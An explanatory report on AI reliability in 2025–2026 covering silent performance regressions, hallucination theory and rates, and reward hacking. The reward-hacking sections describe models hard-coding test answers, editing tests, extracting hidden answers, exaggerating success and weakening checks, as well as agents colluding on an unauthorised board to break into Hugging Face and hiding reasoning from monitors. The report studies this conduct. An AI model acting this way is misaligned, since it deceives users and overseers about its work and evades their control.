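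The team also found that customers were connecting more external tools to Codex and using increasingly complex setups. Codex would fail more often on harder work, so users could sincerely believe it had become worse even if it had not changed.

AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged on X in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users. This second-hand report of a short statement confirms that OpenAI saw a problem but gives little information about how large it was.

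The complaints about GPT-6 Astra have no confirmed cause. In online discussions, some programmers wrote that Astra was not noticeably better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used more tokens. One said it had overlooked a serious flaw in its own approach to a task. Others thought Astra was cheaper in the end because it solved problems faster. Shortly before Astra's release in September 2026, users had also complained about Sol, and some reported that it ignored the high effort setting. One user wondered whether OpenAI's preparations for the next model were to blame.

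Users who say Sol deteriorated are alleging a silent regression, while most complaints about Astra are only that a new model was disappointing. Anecdotes cannot settle either claim. Astra scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, but users may still find it no better at everyday work if Sol already handled that work well. Settings could also explain part of the disagreement, because Astra's score in that harness depended heavily on the effort setting.

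### How to test for a silent decline

A useful test repeats a fixed set of tasks and grades them automatically. Fixed tasks keep harder work from being mistaken for a worse model, and automatic grading keeps standards from rising as the novelty wears off. Each task needs several runs because results vary by chance. The tester should also use the same version of the harness (the program around the model), with the same instructions and settings, so that a change in the score must come from the model or its servers.

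But a pinned harness can hide the kind of fault that Claude Code had. A tester who had kept using the February version with effort fixed at high would probably have seen no decline in March or April. It is better to test both a pinned harness and the latest release at its default settings. If both scores fall, the likely cause is the model or its servers. If only the latest release's score falls, the cause is the product.

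The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose an agent used to complete 80% of tasks and a tester wants to detect a fall to 77%. Each run either passes or fails, so with success rate *p* its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For a comparison of two versions, the number of runs needed for each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.77, the result is 7.84 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,940 runs per version and nearly 5,900 in total. If a long record has already established the 80% precisely, about 1,400 new runs are enough.

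| Drop from 80% | Runs per version | Time at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 6 days |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 22 days |
| 3 points | 2,940 | 59 days |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 17 months |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. This helps explain why Anthropic's evaluations did not catch the routing error of August 2025 in its first weeks, when it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a score of 80% on a test made up of single requests would have fallen only to 79.4%. Detecting that drop takes more than 60,000 runs per version. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, fewer than 200 runs per version would have been enough.

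Repeating the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because the tester no longer has to allow for differences in difficulty between samples. If an agent always completes 70 of 100 tasks, never completes 10, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, its average is still 80%, but only the last 20 tasks vary from run to run. If the variation stays about the same after the drop, roughly 870 runs per version are enough, or about nine per task. The result then applies only to those 100 tasks, and the calculation assumes that runs fail independently. An overloaded server can spoil a whole day's runs, so testers should spread them over many days.

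### Independent tracking in 2026

MarginLab, which is not affiliated with the model developers, runs a public tracker of Claude Code. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Each day the tracker runs the latest release of Claude Code on 50 software-engineering tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark, and it also reports weekly and monthly results. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must exceed about 13.8% to be statistically significant with one day's 50 results, 4.8% with 350 results, and 2.3% with 1,400.

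These thresholds roughly indicate which of the spring's faults such a tracker could have detected. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, or about 1,700 runs, so a drop of a few points should have been visible if the tracker used the default setting. The word limits lasted four days, or about 200 runs, so a change would have had to be around 7% to stand out, and Anthropic measured only 3%. The caching bug would have appeared only if a task had been left idle for an hour.

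The tracker did show a decline earlier in the year. In the Hacker News post *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, from around the end of January, qwesr123 pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. The Claude Code team said it had rolled back a harness fault that was live from 26 to 28 January. That fault can hardly explain the drop, because it would have had to lower the score by 60 points on two days to lower a 30-day average by 4 points. The tracker always uses the latest release, with no pinned version for comparison, so it cannot show whether the product, the model or the servers caused the rest.

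Daily figures are the easiest to misread. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day, will produce about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown plots each day's pass rate with a 90% confidence interval. Over 95 days, nine or ten of those intervals should miss the true rate by chance, so a single bad day is not evidence of a decline.

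## Hallucination: a failure that shrinks without disappearing

Hallucination, in which a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact, has lasted through every generation of language models. Unlike the faults in Claude Code, which ended when Anthropic reversed three changes, it does not come from any single change. Developers have reduced it a great deal since 2025, though some new models hallucinated more than the ones they replaced.

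### The reversal of 2025

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. METR tested early versions and found them more capable than other public models at working autonomously. But according to their system card (OpenAI, 2025), both hallucinated at least twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people.

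| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. The result for o3 was more surprising because o3 also gave more correct answers than o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, but wrote that the cause needed more research.

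The figures fit that explanation. In each column the two rates add up to no more than 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all questions and that the model declined the rest. If so, o1 answered 63 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o3 answered 92, with 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. The share of answers that were false rose from about 25% to 36%, so o3 was mostly guessing on questions o1 would have declined.

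Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines, because OpenAI had shared almost nothing about how the benchmark works. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose only 7 points from o1 to o3.

### Why pre-training produces errors on rare facts

Five months later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offered a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

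Pre-training text is not labeled true or false. A model can still learn spelling from it, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. But no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model of any size cannot work out a birthday it hasn't seen.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible falsehoods. The paper proves that

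share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often they really occur in the training text.

The proof covers the two ways a model can sort a statement wrongly. If it gives a falsehood a probability above the threshold, it will sometimes write that falsehood. If it gives a true statement too little probability, nearly all of the missing probability goes to falsehoods, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one. When a fact follows no pattern and the model has never seen it, sorting is little better than chance, and the bound approaches 100%.

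A badly calibrated model could avoid the bound, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. But pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

The paper uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well remember those birthdays, but their share indicates how many others it never saw.

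For birthdays, the exact theorem subtracts three terms from that 20%: 2/364, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* and δ, where *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration (δ = 0), the first two terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the floor is 18%. With one million examples, the second term is nearly 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

Other errors come from weaknesses that a better model can overcome. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Better reasoning should therefore remove some kinds of hallucination but have almost no effect on others.

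A finished product could still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline in the same way, so they also have to explain why it hasn't fully done so.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 50% confident in an answer earns 0.5 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess. Guessing has a higher expected score even when the chance of being right is small, such as 1 in 365 for a birthday.

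If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. In general, with confidence *p* and a penalty of *c* points, guessing scores better than abstaining only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Confidence | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
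| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

The zeros mark the confidence at which guessing and abstaining are equally good. To set that point at a chosen level *t*, a benchmark needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). (The paper gives 2 points as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains some falsehoods. A developer who wants higher benchmark scores therefore has a reason to train models that guess.

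OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post accompanying the paper, shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The last two columns below show the same results with penalties applied, per 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
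|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses the ranking. But the newer model also guesses too much. More than half of its answers were wrong, and at either penalty it would have scored better by declining every question.

The paper proposes changing the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests have little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing. Each question would state the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence a model needs before it should answer. One model could then adapt to every threshold, and testers could check whether it does. Without a stated threshold, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, and no single model will suit every threshold.

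### Objections to the argument

The mathematics depends on what counts as a fact. The argument extends a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that this framework has no independent notion of truth. In it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version is less exposed to this problem because, although it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, true statements missing from the text can count as valid.

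It also treats an answer as either right or wrong, so a long biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. Kalai and colleagues accept that degrees of error would be more natural for open-ended writing, and that a model can express doubt in subtler ways than "I don't know", such as leaving out a doubtful detail.

Web search reduces hallucinations because a model can look up a birthday it never learned. But the argument still holds, because a model that finds nothing scores better by guessing than by reporting that it found nothing. Search also does little to prevent miscounted letters or other mistakes about the user's own text.

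The claim about benchmarks is the least secure part. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They affect models only through what developers choose to train for, and the paper supports this link with a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment. OpenAI reduced hallucinations while right-or-wrong grading was still the norm, which suggests that the incentive is weaker than the paper implies. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, gives the share of ChatGPT responses with at least one major false claim as 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning model. The average number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the improvement did not come mainly from saying less.

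That is compatible with a weaker version of the argument, in which grading slows progress but doesn't prevent it. It also means reformed benchmarks might help less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

Some evaluators have since started to penalise falsehoods in prominent tests. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, based its general ranking on ten tests, including one with a penalty for wrong answers. In its version of a benchmark for legal work, an otherwise perfect document now gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

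### Error rates in late 2026

That ranking uses Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which provides the most useful independent series of results. The test began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Its net score is effectively the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Models cannot search the web during the test, so it measures how much they can recall and whether they decline questions they can't answer correctly.

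Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when the test came out in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so it doesn't explain the rise in the top score.

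The same page also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly two-thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and declined most of the rest.

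Claude Fable 5.1 would rank first under right-or-wrong grading, but Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it if each wrong answer loses a little over half a point. These two models, among the best of late 2026, differ in the way that o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini did in 2025, though both have far more knowledge. A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. OpenAI makes the related point in its post that a model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to determine how confident to be in its answer.

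OpenAI's internal tests also show large gains. On a set of prompts that tend to induce errors, GPT-5.6 Terra erred on 53.6% at low reasoning effort and its successor GPT-6.1 Terra on 16.7%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*. At maximum effort, the rate fell by 18 points to 4.3%, which puts the older model at about 22%. The new model made fewer errors at low effort than the old one did at maximum effort, but it still erred almost four times as often at low effort as at maximum.

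OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, particularly at very low reasoning settings, but the card gives the rates only in a chart. OpenAI warns that these rates are much higher than those in ordinary use.

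Such a test can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, independently. On questions selected because the first model got them wrong, the second will still get only 10% wrong and will seem far better, although the two are equally good. OpenAI selected conversations that went wrong with earlier models, which probably gives GPT-6 Astra some advantage of this kind. The same applies to the GPT-6.1 Terra figures if OpenAI chose those prompts from its older models' mistakes. AA-Omniscience is therefore better evidence that models have improved, even though it is further from everyday use.

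The decline has been uneven. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, reports that the share of responses with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5's reasoning model to 8.8% for GPT-5.1's, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2's. The earlier card gave 4.8% for GPT-5, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one trend. In May 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, according to AI Tools Verified (2026). Five months later, the update to GPT-6 Luna increased factual errors again.

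Independent tests of deployed assistants can give much worse results. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi. That test dates from 2025, so it doesn't show the error rates of GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. News is also a hard subject, because events happen after a model's training and the assistant has to rely on what it finds. Still, no single rate can be treated as the error rate of chatbots, because tests measure different things. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning model, but it counted major false claims across ordinary ChatGPT use, while the broadcasters judged how faithfully assistants represented the news.

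### Errors per user, and errors that nobody notices

Nearly all of these figures are errors per answer or per question, but the number of errors a person encounters also depends on how much they use the model. At o3's rate of 22.0%, someone who asked 10 questions a day would get about 2.2 answers with a major false claim. At the newer rate of 4.8%, someone who asked 50 questions a day would get about 2.4, slightly more even though the model is much more accurate. None of the tests above measures errors per user, so it is unclear whether people now encounter more errors or fewer.

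Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 8 claims has about an 8% chance of containing an error, and a research report with 100 claims has a 63% chance. As people move from short questions to long reports, the number of errors per document can rise even if the error rate per claim falls.

There is little evidence on how hard the remaining errors are to notice. Kalai and colleagues' theory suggests that they are becoming harder to spot. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in their training text. The remaining errors should be concentrated in obscure facts, which readers are also least likely to know. Bluffs also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn", and a precise date may seem more trustworthy.

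People may also check less as models improve. Suppose a user checks 90% of the answers from a model that is wrong 22% of the time, and catches every error in the answers they check. They miss about 2.2 errors per 100 answers. If they trust a newer model with a 4.8% error rate enough to check only 20% of its answers, they miss about 3.8. The checking rates are invented, but a better model could leave a careful user with more false beliefs in this way. A model that accurately signalled how uncertain each answer was would help the user choose which answers to check, which is one reason Princeton's researchers measure predictability separately from accuracy. Agents that misreport their own work pose a harder problem, because users often delegate work so that they don't have to follow each step.

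OpenAI's test with flagged conversations can't show whether errors are becoming harder to notice, because it contains only errors that users noticed and reported. To measure the errors users missed, a tester would have to check every claim in a random sample of ordinary answers and compare the errors found with the ones users had caught.

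## Reward hacking and the capability scores it distorts

Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages models to guess. Grading can also allow reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task's designer intended, and can even earn full credit without doing the task at all. Users may then receive work that only looks finished. Reward hacking also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because it can raise a weak model's score or, under some scoring rules, lower a strong model's.

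### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests check 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct function applies the calendar's rule about multiples of 4, 100 and 400. An agent that can read the tests could instead write a function that returns true for 2000 and 2024 and false for every other year. This function would pass all four tests but get 2028 wrong.

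*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark for reward hacking in programming. It gives agents problems in a setting where they can easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. It detects hacks with hidden tests, checks for edited test files, and a language model judge. A hidden test for 2028, for example, would expose a leap-year function hard-coded to the years in the visible tests. But the judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

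### Why training encourages it

If the grader in reinforcement learning runs tests, a function that hard-codes the expected outputs earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces both equally.

Training favors hacking most on hard tasks. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a task succeed 5% of the time, its hacks pass 90% of the time, and each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. The odds of hacking then grow 18-fold (90/5) each round. A model that starts by hacking in 1% of attempts would hack in 15% after one round, 77% after two and 98% after three. On an easy task where honest attempts also succeed 90% of the time, the share would stay at 1%. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction.

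There is some evidence for this effect in real models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%, though this covers only one model family on one benchmark. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader over conflicting human instructions as training progressed.

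Similar failures also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero describes image models that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### From METR's findings in 2025 to the models of late 2026

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models had not misunderstood the request, since when asked, they disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would not want it. Hacking also depended heavily on the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found it in 30.4% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks but in only 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. The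 paper suggests that o3 may have hacked the research tasks more because it could see their scoring function.

Telling models not to cheat did little to reduce reward hacking in a METR test that Rogero reproduces. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer likely intended. Such instructions worked better by 2026. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) found that telling agents not to hack lowered the rate without eliminating it, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still hacked far more than the other models.

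Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI provide the best independent evidence of change over time. They audited 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a benchmark task. Language models judged each run, which counted as a confirmed hack only if there was evidence of a specific exploit, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. To check the judgments, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed on 31, and the language models gave the same verdict on all 31.

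The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. The table covers tasks that all of the developer's earlier models had passed.

| Model | Tasks passed | With a confirmed hack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
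| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Reward hacking rose steeply and then fell even more steeply, mostly because models stopped copying reference solutions from the project's version history. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the decline to better alignment, since access to the version history and the internet varied between test setups and the newest models may have had fewer opportunities to hack.

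The table also shows how hacking distorts a score. GPT-6 Astra passed slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 against 104, but the number passed without a confirmed hack nearly tripled, from 33 to 96. Part of the fall in passes is due to how the tasks were selected, because Astra could at best equal Sol on tasks that Sol had already passed. Still, a developer that removes hacking can make its model look worse on a benchmark that doesn't check for it.

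### Gray Swan's comparison of December 2026

The latest independent comparison comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched it on 1 December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

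Gray Swan's launch announcement (2026) gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models. GPT-6.2 Astra is not among them, and 0.7% is below the supposed lowest rate of 0.8%, so the two accounts do not match exactly.

The small differences between the top models mean little. There are only 25 scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% is possible only if each was run several times. If each was run five times, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked once in 125 runs, and its true rate could be as high as about 4%. The difference between one hack and five could easily be due to chance. The gap between these models and those above 50% is far too large to be due to chance.

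Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, controls the reporting and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also does private evaluations for AI developers. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Gray Swan reward-hacking benchmark among Beam's pre-release outside tests. Developers can use such tests to find and fix problems, but a model tuned on similar scenarios may do better on the tracker than on unfamiliar work.

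A ranking from 25 scenarios may also not carry over to other tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that the same four models hacked 78–100% of the tasks on one benchmark, whose tests contradict the instructions, but at most 2% on EvilGenie. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found hacking in most runs on one task and in none on a set of competition maths problems. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly hacked by writing training data from the test questions, while GPT models occasionally repeated an experiment and kept the luckiest result.

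This dependence on the task may explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third that found the opposite.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, reward hacking prevented METR from getting a usable estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

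The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is counted can change the result, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Sol attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails twice without cheating, and cheats in the other five runs. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 out of 5 if those runs are discarded, and 8 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

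Using the standard rule to measure ability means assuming that Sol could not have solved the task honestly in any run where it cheated, so 11.3 hours is a cautious estimate of its skill. Measuring how much real work a user would get doesn't require this assumption, because a faked solution is useless whether or not Sol could have solved the task honestly. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has to consider ability that cheating conceals.

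Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated assumes that it would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as in the rest. This is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck, because the discarded runs would then be the ones most likely to fail. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of continuous time.

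Counting cheating as success assumes that Sol could have solved every such task without cheating, or that finding the exploit was equally good evidence of skill. The result of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is also an extrapolation, because the tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, though METR wrote that the review changed none of its conclusions.

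### What this does to a trend line

If time horizons double every four months, the choice of rule can shift Sol's result by about 18 months of progress, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours. The difference between 11.3 and 71 hours is nearly 11 months. The standard rule's confidence interval alone spans three doublings, or a year. A chart that shows Sol at 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, and could suggest that progress had stalled, while one that shows it at 270 hours would suggest a sudden acceleration.

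A change in how often a model cheats can also look like a change in skill. Suppose the next model is as skilled as Sol on the invented 20-hour task but never cheats, and solves half of the runs in which Sol cheated. Its success rate would be 55%, which looks like a large improvement on Sol's 30% under the standard rule, but a regression from 80% if the earlier tester counted cheating as success.

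METR used the long-term trend to judge which of Sol's scores was plausible, so Sol's result is not independent evidence that the trend continued. It is safer to show the three estimates as a range, or to leave Sol out when fitting the trend line.

Better-protected benchmarks reduce the problem. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on very long software projects, with several layers of defence against hacking. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, an agent took a step towards a hack, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained a clear one. None of the 132 hacked submissions earned any reward. The audit may have missed some hacks, but the result shows that scores can stay largely undistorted even when models keep trying to hack the benchmark.

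Closing one loophole may leave another open. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected answer in one task and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts, a model found a second copy elsewhere. They recommend testing every repair with new runs and checking that the task can still be solved honestly. After they repaired another task, only one of nine new attempts succeeded, which suggests that the task was much harder than its earlier pass rate implied.

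### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

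METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is a more specific goal than stealing the answers, and it fits a model whose training has made the grader important to it. The conclusion is an inference from the agents' messages and reasoning, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

The incident shows that reward hacking can harm people as well as produce wrong scores. While a hard-coded leap-year function harms whoever relies on it, agents with powerful tools can harm people unconnected to the test. Rogero adds that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for over two months before the attack. OpenAI found out in early July, removed the models' access and continued the training. Training would have reinforced the exploits if they had helped the models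 score well.

### Whether low rates show that the habit has gone

A low hacking rate can mean that a model no longer tends to hack, that the test offered few opportunities to hack, or that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. Models can sometimes recognise tests. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers.

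Tests may overstate or understate how often models hack rewards in ordinary use, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. It may hack more on a capability test, as Claude did, because a score is at stake, and less on a test of its honesty.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can search it for signs of cheating. But if training penalises a model for what the monitors find, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and go on hacking, as Rogero explains. METR was therefore reassured that OpenAI had not trained Sol on its visible reasoning, and that Sol's faults were fairly obvious. METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because that model might have learned to evade detection. The low hacking rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect either real improvement or learned evasion, and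 the rates alone cannot show which.

In a gentler method called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so it does not learn to disobey them. Anthropic found that models that learned to hack also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage safety research, and inoculation prompting reduced this spread from hacking to other bad behavior. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why it works and that it has known gaps.

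Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. Transluce, a research group, checked real coding sessions for agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases, according to Rogero. This shows that agents also cheat outside tests, though the sessions do not cover the newest models.

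Rare hacking is also easy to miss. If a model hacks in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some testers told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks to test a model before release, and that they share limited access with other testers (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

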